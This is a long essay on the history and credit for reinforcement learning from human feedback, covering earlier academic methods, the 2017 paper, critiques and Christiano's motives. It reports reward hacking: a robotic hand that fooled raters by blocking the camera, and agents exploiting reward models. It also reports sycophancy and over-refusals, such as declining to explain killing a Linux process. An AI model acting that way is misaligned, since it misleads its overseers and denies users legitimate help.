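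Dai argues that OpenAI and Anthropic say they are trying to make superintelligence safe, but they also have customers. They need to find out what those customers like and make more of it, which is what RLHF does. In her view, the companies' standard that a chatbot should be helpful, harmless and honest suits a commercial assistant very well, but it is much less clear how it would prevent a catastrophe. She finds it "just a bit too coincidental" that the main directions in alignment research are so good for building products.

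Dai supports this by arguing that RLHF rewards answers that sound good to the people who rate them, so it may change a model's surface behavior but leave much of what lies underneath. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. ChatGPT produced "Mei Ling" and Claude produced "Mei Chen", and both students were shy, studious and diligent but chafed against their parents' high expectations. A model can learn never to use a racial slur and still produce stereotypes. This is one informal test of two chatbots from 2023, so it illustrates the worry but doesn't measure how common the problem is.

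Dai believes that most people at OpenAI are sincerely interested in the work, but that an organisation's objectives differ from those of the people in it. She doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and she doesn't want the work to stop. Her argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on showing that anyone lied.

Her best evidence, in a footnote, is that Meta used the same alignment techniques on its Llama 2 models and presented them as a way to close the gap between open research and the highly capable models that other companies kept closed. Meta didn't need a theory of human extinction to see the point of RLHF, because it wanted a better model.

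Dai's only remark about origins is that focus groups for product design and marketing were "the original" reinforcement learning with human feedback. If she meant this literally, it would add market researchers to the list of RLHF's ancestors, alongside Bentham and the French logicians. But a designer thinks about what a focus group said and decides what to change, whereas RLHF training uses the reward model's scores directly, and nobody reads most of them. The remark is at least half a joke, and Dai's argument doesn't depend on it.

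The claim that RLHF serves products can't easily explain why six researchers took it up in 2017. Christiano and his co-authors worked on simulated robots and video games. The simulated backflip they produced had no commercial use, and RLHF's commercial uses came years later. Those uses might explain why companies kept investing in RLHF while other ideas from safety researchers stayed in the laboratory.

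Safety researchers can also reply that a feature may both help sell a product and make it safer, as seat belts do for cars. Dai allows that OpenAI and Anthropic might manage both, but doubts that they will, given their incentives. She also admits that some people in the safety community who worry about extinction share her concerns about these companies.

### The claim that RLHF is inadequate

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue at length that RLHF is "deeply insufficient" for making AI safe or ethical. They work at universities in Sweden and the Netherlands and published in a journal of technology ethics. They accept that feedback has improved language models in various ways, but dispute the further claim that a model trained this way conforms to human values.

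The critics begin with the standard that raters apply. The researchers who proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" said they chose the words partly because they were simple and memorable. Anthropic's researchers later let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In the critics' view, this leaves some difficult ethical decisions to people who may be poorly paid and who have a reason to guess what a mostly American employer would like to hear. The model trained on their judgments is then presented to everyone as reflecting human values.

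The three words also conflict with one another. A very cautious model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. A very obliging one will agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite evidence that human raters and reward models sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" may also seem friendlier, but the apology suggests an inner life that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues say the chatbot lacks.

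None of this concerns who invented RLHF. If anything, what Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues say about the history supports the advocates. They write that the use of feedback on language models grew rapidly after the 2017 paper, and they credit Christiano and his co-authors with showing that people could guide an agent through complex tasks while judging less than one per cent of what it did.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object to a different word, "alignment". They cite Kirk and others, who call it an "empty signifier", a term without a clear meaning that people use as a placeholder for something they all vaguely approve of. They add that stories about alignment affect what the public expects from AI, and therefore where investors and governments put their money. These ethics critics' version of the complaint about a new name is that the label promises more than the method delivers,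 whoever had the method first.

Many people who work on AI safety would agree with much of this. Casper and colleagues, some of whom belong to the safety community, wrote one of the most thorough lists of RLHF's failures. In one experiment they cite, a simulated robotic hand was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it seemed to be reaching it. In another, people who checked a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues consider some of the problems they list fundamental, meaning that fully solving them would require a method other than RLHF.

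Casper and colleagues also distinguish between RLHF as a strategy for aligning AI systems and RLHF as an engineering tool for getting a product to behave, a distinction that would have helped many people in this dispute. They call for a critical examination of how the two relate. Dai complains that companies describe their use of the tool as if it were progress on the strategy. The advocates' list of achievements is open to the same complaint, because Alexander justifies including RLHF by pointing to the success of ChatGPT, which is evidence about the tool.

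### Critics of the community

Some scholars study the safety community itself more than its techniques. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA told a 2024 workshop that the community has close ties to effective altruism and has largely become a culture with its "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims", according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper from the same research, describes how the community's ideas spread through careers advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. An abstract for one of Ahmed's talks, published by Princeton CITP, adds that people need to understand how this culture combines moral convictions with claims of knowledge before they can evaluate those claims.

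Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related point that safety researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. It contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which researchers formalised inside universities.

These descriptions of a community don't amount to a claim that RLHF is old, inadequate or commercial, but they do suggest how credit for RLHF could have shifted to Christiano. Someone who learned about AI from the community's forums would probably have come across his blog posts long before a conference paper on preference-based reinforcement learning, and might honestly believe that the subject started with him. But this is a guess about people's reading habits. The 2017 paper is a counterexample to the picture of an isolated culture, since it cites academic predecessors and uses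 their terminology.

### How the strands fit together

The academic and ethical arguments don't support each other much. Critics who make the academic argument consider RLHF valuable and say that university researchers deserve more of the credit for it. The ethics critics think much less of the method. If RLHF is mostly a way to sell chatbots that flatter people, there is less credit to share, and perhaps some blame.

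The two arguments also have different consequences for the safety field. If university researchers had already done most of the work, the field loses its best evidence of independence from mainstream machine learning. Dai's argument leaves that evidence intact, since an advocate could accept nearly everything in her essay and still say that safety researchers gave the industry one of its standard tools. But that would be awkward to boast about, because the community set out to prevent catastrophes, and Dai's main point is that making a better chatbot is a different problem.

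## What was new in the 2017 paper

Safety advocates and academic critics agree that the 2017 paper built on earlier research, but they disagree about how much it added. The best evidence is in the papers, because they describe what the human supplied, what the program learned from it, how the agent used what was learned, and which tasks the agent could then do.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris. A person watched the agent play and signalled approval or disapproval of where it put each piece. The program described the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and learned a weight for each one. To predict the person's reaction to a placement, it worked out how much each number would change, multiplied each change by its weight and added the results. If the person disapproved of a placement that left a hole, the weight on holes went down,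 and the agent became less likely to leave another.

TAMER learned a reward model from human feedback nine years before the 2017 paper, but its agent used the model in a much simpler way. It chose the placement with the highest predicted reward and didn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that the person had already taken the long-term consequences into account. They wrote that their algorithm should not be seen as reinforcement learning in the textbook sense.

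Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained the Tetris agent. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the closest competitor that learned without a human needed 120 games to reach 50. It then stopped improving, and most of the trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach it anything more. The best programs that learned by themselves eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Knox and Stone suspected that their way of updating the weights was limiting the agent, or that a weighted sum was too simple to represent what the trainers wanted.

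Knox and Stone soon brought in reinforcement learning. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), they tried eight ways of adding a learned model of human feedback to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, and reported better results than with either the model or the agent alone. The agent still had a hand-written reward, so this work didn't address the case Christiano and his co-authors cared about, where nobody can write one.

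### Comparisons instead of scores

Knox and Stone recognised that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so a move that earned a good score in the first game may earn a bad one in the fifth. Comparisons avoid some of this problem because a person can say which of two attempts is better without deciding how good either is.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tried comparisons on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). They were interested in swarms, where an engineer may know what the whole swarm should do but not what to reward each robot for. Their next paper, *APRIL* (2012), is one of the two that Christiano and his co-authors single out as closest to their own.

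APRIL works in rounds. The agent performs a complete run of the task, an expert says whether it beats the best run so far, and the agent uses the answer to decide what to try next. The program sorts the readings from the agent's sensors and motors into clusters, describes each run by the share of time spent in each cluster, and learns a weight for every cluster:

score of a run = w₁ × (share of time in cluster 1) + w₂ × (share of time in cluster 2) + …

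Suppose a robot spends 80 per cent of a run moving freely and 20 per cent pushing against a wall, and the weights for these are 1 and −1. The run scores 0.6. Training adjusts the weights to keep them small and to make the preferred run in each comparison outscore the other by at least 1, and it penalises any shortfall.

A dozen rankings can fit many different sets of weights, so the agent chooses its next run by considering both the weights under which a candidate would beat the current best and those under which it would lose. It then picks the candidate with the largest expected improvement. Most of the paper's technical work is about making this choice well, so that the expert has to answer as few questions as possible.

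Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two small problems. In one, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. In the other, the agent sets the dose of a cancer drug over twelve months, where a higher dose shrinks the tumour but poisons the patient. The agent was already a neural network, but a tiny one, with 37 adjustable numbers for the car and 397 for the drug. After about 15 rankings, it did as well as a program that had started from an expert's demonstration. The rankings in these tests came from a rule that stood in for a human expert. In the drug problem, the rule favoured the treatment that ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity.

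For future work, the APRIL paper proposed trying the method on large-scale robotics. It also suggested that an expert might like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it, so a program could learn preferences about fragments. In 2014, *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, allowed for users who judge badly and reported that its system needed only a handful of interactions.

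Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli were already using fragments in 2012. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, they showed the expert two short clips that began from the same situation and asked which was more like the desired behaviour. They argued that short clips are easier to judge than whole solutions. They assumed that the expert had an ideal policy in mind, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Instead of learning a reward, their program worked out which policies were most probable given the expert's answers and adopted the most probable one it found.

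Wilson and colleagues tried this on four standard problems, including the car on the hill and a bicycle that has to stay upright. On the car problem, the program needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 well-chosen ones, but on the bicycle problem the choice of questions made little difference. The expert was again simulated, this time by a program that had a good policy, compared the clips with it and answered with some random error.

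Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2012, wanted to do without numerical rewards. They argued that the numbers are often arbitrary, citing a medical study that had assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. In football, they pointed out, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. Their agent learned to rank the available actions in each situation. Their framework also allowed two runs to be incomparable, for instance when one treatment controls the tumour better and another is less toxic. The first version of their method didn't use human judgments either, because a program derived the preferences from the measured results of trial runs.

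The 2017 method turns every comparison into a number, unlike the method of Fürnkranz and colleagues. It is closer to APRIL, which also learned a score, and to the method of Wilson and colleagues, which also used short clips.

### How the 2017 method works

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach as" Akrour and colleagues' papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They say their "key contribution is to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". They also claim that their agents learned far more complicated behaviour than earlier ones had.

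Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts and learns from the rewards that the reward model predicts. The second cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The third discards the "can't tell" answers and adjusts the reward model to fit all the others so far.

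The reward model gives every moment of a clip a reward. Let R_A be the sum of those rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The model's prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The loss is −ln P(A preferred to B) if the human chose A, −ln P(B preferred to A) if the human chose B, and the average of the two for a tie. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss.

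Suppose the rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the rewards in the chosen clip and lowering them in the other. The adjustment is almost three times as large when the person chose B, because the prediction was further off.

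The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same result as totals of 2 and 1. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, and the researchers rescale the rewards before the agent uses them.

None of this mathematics was new. Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952, and APRIL's penalty serves a similar purpose. If two runs score 2 and 1, APRIL's penalty is 0 when the expert preferred the first run, because it leads by the required margin of 1, and 2 when the expert preferred the second. The 2017 loss changes more smoothly and expresses the prediction as a probability, but someone who knew APRIL would have recognised the idea at once.

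The bigger change is in the model that produces the score. APRIL's weighted sum works only if the clusters already capture what the person cares about. For the Atari games, the 2017 reward model was a neural network that received four consecutive screen images and had to learn, for example, that a certain pattern of pixels is an enemy ship. Knox and Stone had given their program the number of holes in the Tetris board, but the Atari reward model received nothing equivalent. The agent was a second large network that received the same images.

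Large networks created practical problems that hadn't come up in the older papers. The reward model keeps changing while the agent learns from it, so Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate changing rewards. They trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which limits the effect of a mistaken click when the model is very confident. If the summed predicted rewards of two clips differ by 10 and the person clicks the lower-scoring clip by mistake, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, while the adjusted one gives about 3.

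Judging by the paper, Christiano and colleagues had to make quite a few changes to get human feedback to work with large networks, but none of them was a deep idea. They used two existing reinforcement learning algorithms, mostly with their usual settings. They still had to find out whether these would work with human feedback, and what would make them fail.

### The experiments

The main experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. All of these have a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to grade it afterwards. To keep the reward hidden, they blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also kept episodes running when a robot fell over, because the agent would have learned from the ending that falling was bad.

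"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared three ways of learning: from comparisons made by people, from comparisons made by a program that knew the true reward, and from the true reward itself by ordinary reinforcement learning.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where it did better. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved more useful than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright.

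The Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 questions per game. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the program were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agent eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved substantially but never caught up, even though the program answered every question correctly. Answers from people usually worked as well as the program's or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, where the agent has to overtake other cars and rarely does so by chance, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so the agent they trained beat the ordinary version of the same algorithm.

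The results for human feedback are less solid than those for the program. Each curve for the program averages three or five runs, while each curve for human feedback comes from a single run. Progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor worked irregular hours. The general finding that people can train such agents at all doesn't depend on small differences between curves, but the rankings on individual games might.

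### How little feedback it took

The experiments with real feedback each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. One version of the paper's abstract gives the share of the agent's interactions that people judged as less than one per cent, while the abstract of the conference version gives it as about 0.1 per cent. The appendix has enough detail for a rough check of the Atari experiments. A run lasted 50 million steps, which at 15 steps a second is more than 900 hours of play. The 5,500 pairs of clips total about five hours, or roughly half of one per cent of that play, assuming that a step means the same thing throughout.

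At this level, human time was no longer the obvious obstacle. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in feedback at the US minimum wage, and concluded that there was little point in reducing the feedback much further. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but used less than ten times as much human time, because people can quickly judge a clip of a second or two.

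The backflip is the paper's best-known result because the simulator has no reward for it. Hopper, a standard one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background confused it. The evidence for these behaviours is a set of videos, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so these results show what the method can do when experts use it.

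### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. For these tests they used answers from the program rather than from people.

The worst results came from collecting all the comparisons at the start. The agent then moved on to situations that the reward model had never seen, and learned to exploit its mistakes. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The older methods had already gone back to the expert after each round, but this experiment showed what happens to a powerful learner without that step. Researchers could hardly have discovered this on problems as small as APRIL's.

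Short clips worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks, which supports Wilson and colleagues' choice. Predicting comparisons also worked better than predicting numerical scores on those tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

Choosing which comparisons to ask people for mattered less than the older papers would suggest. Akrour et al. and Wilson et al. had put much of their effort into finding the most informative comparison. The 2017 paper used a cruder method, asking for comparisons on which the reward models disagreed, and on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Christiano et al. thought a better criterion, closer to APRIL's, might help, but left it to future work.

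### From clips to answers

Two years later, some of the same people applied the method to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could already produce fluent text. This was a large change, since the 2017 agents had begun by acting at random. People chose the best of four pieces of text, and the reward model gave each piece a single score instead of summing scores over moments.

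To guard against over-optimisation, the 2019 paper subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = score − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

Suppose an answer scores 2, β is 0.1, and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to produce that answer. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7. With this penalty, about 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the model's writing style. Summarising took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The models mostly copied sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb.

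Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues focused on that problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used larger models, worked more closely with their raters and collected the comparisons in large batches. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written originals 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The paper also showed clear over-optimisation. Past a certain point, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

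*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask for. After the model had learned to imitate people's example answers, raters ranked four to nine of its answers to each prompt, so a ranking of nine produced 36 comparisons. The researchers also mixed some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning, because without it the model got worse at some standard tests. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

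The InstructGPT reward model still used the 2017 formula. With one score per answer, R_A and R_B are the scores of the two answers, and the loss is the same as in the worked example above. Later work added the fluent starting model, the penalty, the written examples and much more data. An advocate can point out that Christiano is an author of all three language model papers, Amodei of the first two and Leike of the third. A critic can reply that many of the other authors are not listed on the 2017 paper, and that the language model itself, which everything else depended on, came from a different line of research.

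### What remains of the recipe

Developers have since replaced parts of the method, starting with the human judge. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare answers for harmlessness according to written principles, and trained the reward model on its choices. They still used human comparisons for helpfulness, and the formula and the reinforcement learning changed little.

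Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model. Their method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), applies the comparison formula to the language model's own probabilities, so the comparisons train the model directly. In outline, this is closer to the method of Wilson and colleagues, who also learned a policy from comparisons without a reward model, than to that of Christiano and colleagues.

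Developers increasingly train models for mathematics and programming without using preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero with fixed rules that checked whether an answer was correct and in the right format. The researchers avoided a learned reward model at this stage because they had found that a model under heavy training can exploit one. This is reinforcement learning with a programmed reward, as it was before TAMER. Neither the academics' preference methods nor the 2017 paper contributed much to it.

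But DeepSeek brought preference-based reward models back for the finished R1, to train it on general requests that no rule can grade. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar mixture of rules where they work, a model that checks answers against a reference where one exists, and a reward model trained on human preferences for the rest. The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about their training, so it is hard to say how much they still rely on human preferences. The 2017 method seems to still be used where it was originally most needed, on tasks where people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write a test for it.

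### What each side can claim

The critics are right that the idea behind RLHF predates the 2017 paper. Academics had already published methods for training a reward model on human feedback, using comparisons instead of scores, showing people short clips, asking them questions repeatedly during training, and choosing which questions to ask. Alexander's argument depends on RLHF having begun with the 2017 paper, but the paper's own description of its debt to Akrour and colleagues is enough to show that it didn't.

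The advocates are right that the paper did more than rename earlier work. In the tests described above, TAMER used human trainers but no reinforcement learning, while the 2012 preference papers used simulated experts and problems with only a handful of variables. Christiano and colleagues had people who knew nothing about the algorithm train large networks to play video games from screen images, and showed that this was affordable. This supports the claim that safety researchers made an existing idea work, which is a real contribution to machine learning, though a smaller one than inventing the idea.

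The comparison with AlphaGo is fairly accurate, since both projects combined old principles with large networks and found out what else had to change. However, Christiano and colleagues describe their paper as part of a recent trend of scaling up methods for learning rewards, and cite other groups who were doing the same with demonstrations. This is a problem for the advocates, because if several groups were moving in that direction, another might have scaled up learning from preferences before long.

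| Method | What the human supplied | What the program learned | How the agent used it | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Knox and Stone, 2008 | Approval or disapproval of single moves, from nine real trainers | A reward model: a weighted sum of 22 board features | Chose the move with the highest predicted reward, without planning ahead | Tetris, quickly but only to a low level |
| APRIL, Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Whether each complete run beat the best so far (simulated expert) | A score for runs: a weighted sum over clusters of sensor and motor readings | Searched for the policy most likely to improve on the best run | Car on a hill, cancer drug dosing |
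| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Choices between two short clips from the same starting point (simulated expert) | Which policies the expert probably had in mind | Adopted the most probable policy found | Four standard control problems, including a bicycle |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Preferences between runs, which a program derived from measured results | A ranking of the actions in each situation | Took the action ranked highest | Two case studies, one of them on medical treatment |
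| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Choices between clips of one to two seconds, mostly from contractors | A reward model: a neural network, reading screen images in the Atari games | Maximised predicted reward with deep reinforcement learning | Simulated robots, most of seven Atari games, backflips |

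## Whether safety motives and movement ties made the difference

Safety researchers did much of the work to make learning from human feedback, an old idea, practical. That alone doesn't justify crediting their community, because people do many things for reasons unconnected with the groups they belong to. An argument for crediting the community also has to show that these researchers took up human feedback because they were worried about AI, and that others wouldn't have done much the same thing soon afterwards. Crediting effective altruism as well requires evidence that the movement's people or money mattered.

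### Christiano's own account

Paul Christiano explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble because the consequences of a complicated action are hard to judge, and because a system might behave well until it could do harm faster than anyone could correct it. His ideas for dealing with these problems all depended on training systems with expensive human judgments.

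According to Christiano, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought such training was impractical for mundane reasons, and many alignment researchers agreed. They saw little point in discussing how it might go wrong once it worked. So he set out to make it work, partly to get people interested in fixing its flaws. Ethics critics now call RLHF deeply insufficient, and by his account Christiano, its best-known author, already suspected this before he built it.

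Christiano wrote this recollection more than five years after the paper, in answer to people who thought his work had done harm, and he has an interest in showing that he had a good reason for it. Older documents are a better guide to what he thought at the time.

### The older documents

Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* is an undated copy of one of his early essays. He almost certainly wrote it before the 2017 paper, because he treats making the idea work as a challenge for future research. He imagines a system that answers questions in ordinary language. People rate its answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the two train side by side. He suggests that comparisons may work better than scores, and that people should spend their time on the most informative cases. This is close to how companies later trained chatbots.

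Christiano wanted all this for what he called "AI control". The approaches he favoured needed a lot of human involvement, and the cost was already getting in the way of experiments, so he didn't invent the worry about cost in 2023. But the essay also gives the academic critics some support. He described two of the three techniques he discussed as standard topics in machine learning, and he expected the research to be continuous with other people's work. He saw this as an advantage, because safety researchers and everyone else might want the same thing.

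In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Kumar (2016) profiled Christiano for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, while Christiano was still a doctoral student at Berkeley. Christiano explained that people couldn't check every decision a machine made, so they should check the most informative ones, such as a phone's decision to interrupt a call with a calendar reminder. He was already worried about machines that understand more than the people evaluating them, and he proposed using weaker AI systems to help check stronger ones.

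In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) turned this into a procedure. An expert trains a weak agent, for instance by giving it feedback. The expert and the agent then work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. Five months later, he and his co-authors published a working version of the first step, where human feedback is used. The main part of his 2023 account therefore holds up. He was worried about advanced AI before the paper, and he thought human feedback would help but would not be enough.

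The two companies also presented the work as safety research from the start. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) opened with the need to build AI responsibly, and DeepMind presented the method as one of the first results of its collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety. A day later, Amodei and colleagues described the method as a step towards safe AI systems and as typical of the OpenAI safety team's work, which may be why Scott Alexander thought that team had written the paper. The press also linked the work to safety, as in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

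Company announcements are partly advertising, and OpenAI's announcement ended by inviting readers to join its safety team. But Amodei and colleagues also volunteered an embarrassing failure, in which a robotic hand fooled its raters by moving in front of the camera. They dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. This fits Christiano's claim that he wanted to learn how the method fails. The following year, Leike and others made the same method the basis of a general research plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), drawing on lists of problems safety researchers had been compiling since 2015.

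There was also an ordinary scientific reason to do the work, so someone who had never heard of superintelligence could have started the same project. Christiano and colleagues begin their paper by observing that many tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and that overcoming this would greatly expand what deep reinforcement learning could do. They don't mention misaligned AI until the next paragraph.

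### Did other researchers think it was impractical?

Christiano's claim about other people's doubts is harder to check because it depends on private conversations. But his paper's reference list includes many researchers who evidently thought human feedback was worth pursuing. In 2011, a team that included Richard Sutton, who later won the Turing Award, had people train the controller of a prosthesis. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami applied preference learning to dialogue in 2012. Wang, Liang and Manning published *Learning language games through interaction* in 2016. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who read drafts of the 2017 paper, had co-written a 2016 paper on learning rewards from scores.

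Christiano can still be right about the people he talked to. Much of the academic work involved tasks that an agent could learn fairly quickly. In the prosthesis experiment, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the agent learned only while a person was giving it feedback, which seems unworkable for a video game that takes thousands of hours to master. A specialist in deep reinforcement learning could have known all of this research and still thought it would never scale up. Even after the paper appeared, the reporter at The Register thought harder tasks, such as cooking a meal, would need more feedback and might cost a lot.

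The safety motive probably mattered most here. People who try a project that looks expensive and unpromising tend to have an unusual reason to want it, and safety gave Christiano and his manager, Dario Amodei, such a reason. Christiano considered using simulated feedback, much as the academics had done in 2012, but Amodei convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. Without that advice, the paper would have lacked one of the main features that distinguish it from its predecessors.

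The safety motive also helps explain why the work continued for several years while it had little commercial value. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results weren't good enough to pursue on a larger scale. A team with a product to ship might have dropped the idea. But Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was excited about starting with RLHF and then moving on to another alignment technique, in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models with RLHF, and it finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. Ryan Lowe later led the effort to use the results in products, and Jan Leike took over Christiano's team in 2021.

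### The movement's people and money

Christiano and Amodei have the closest ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy disclosed in *OpenAI general support* (2017), a public explanation of a grant, that both men were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. While working at OpenAI, Christiano also gave a talk on alignment that effective altruists published on their main forum.

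These records show that the two men had close friends and colleagues in the movement, but not that either called himself an effective altruist, as Alexander says Christiano does. They also don't cover all the authors. Three worked at DeepMind, and the conference version of Christiano and colleagues' paper lists Tom Brown at Google Brain, another Google AI laboratory. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement mentions effective altruism.

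Even if Alexander were right about volunteer raters from the movement, they would have saved the project very little money. The researchers estimated that five hours of feedback cost about $36, which puts the raters' time for all fifteen main experiments at less than $600. The project needed salaries, computers and a laboratory willing to let people work on it.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and published its reasons in March 2017, three months before the paper. An advocate could easily make too much of the timing, because the paper would probably have appeared without the grant. OpenAI had been operating since 2015 and had other substantial sources of income. It had first asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, so OpenAI could spend the grant on anything. Some of the money may have helped pay Christiano or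 Amodei, but none of it was specifically for human feedback, and DeepMind paid its own researchers.

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted a partnership with OpenAI, which it expected to be more useful than the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research where it looked promising. This may have helped the safety team in the years before its work had any obvious commercial use, but the grant page was written at the start, so it can't show whether it did. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that both sides mostly wanted each other's approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right, OpenAI gained a reputation for taking safety seriously, which is useful for hiring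 people like Christiano but is much less direct than funding the development of an algorithm.

A much smaller grant more plausibly contributed to RLHF. Kumar's profile belongs to a series on researchers whom the Future of Life Institute had chosen to support with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The institute recommended $50,000, about one six-hundredth of the OpenAI grant, for Christiano's project on "counterfactual human oversight", in which a system acts as a human operator would have wanted if the operator had been involved. Christiano mentions the same idea in his essay on efficient feedback, as something that more efficient feedback would make possible. So the movement helped pay for the thinking that led him to RLHF.

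On this evidence, effective altruism's contribution was mostly social. It gave Christiano colleagues who took his problem seriously, and a little money when he was a student. This support had some value, but a sceptic can fairly ask whether he needed it, since he had been thinking about alignment for years and OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams that could employ people like him.

### Would someone else have done it?

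Counterfactual credit is credit for the difference someone made, compared with what would have happened without them. The standard is demanding, so even someone who deserves thanks can fail to meet it. If a person rescues a drowning child just before a lifeguard would have, they deserve thanks but get no counterfactual credit for the child's survival.

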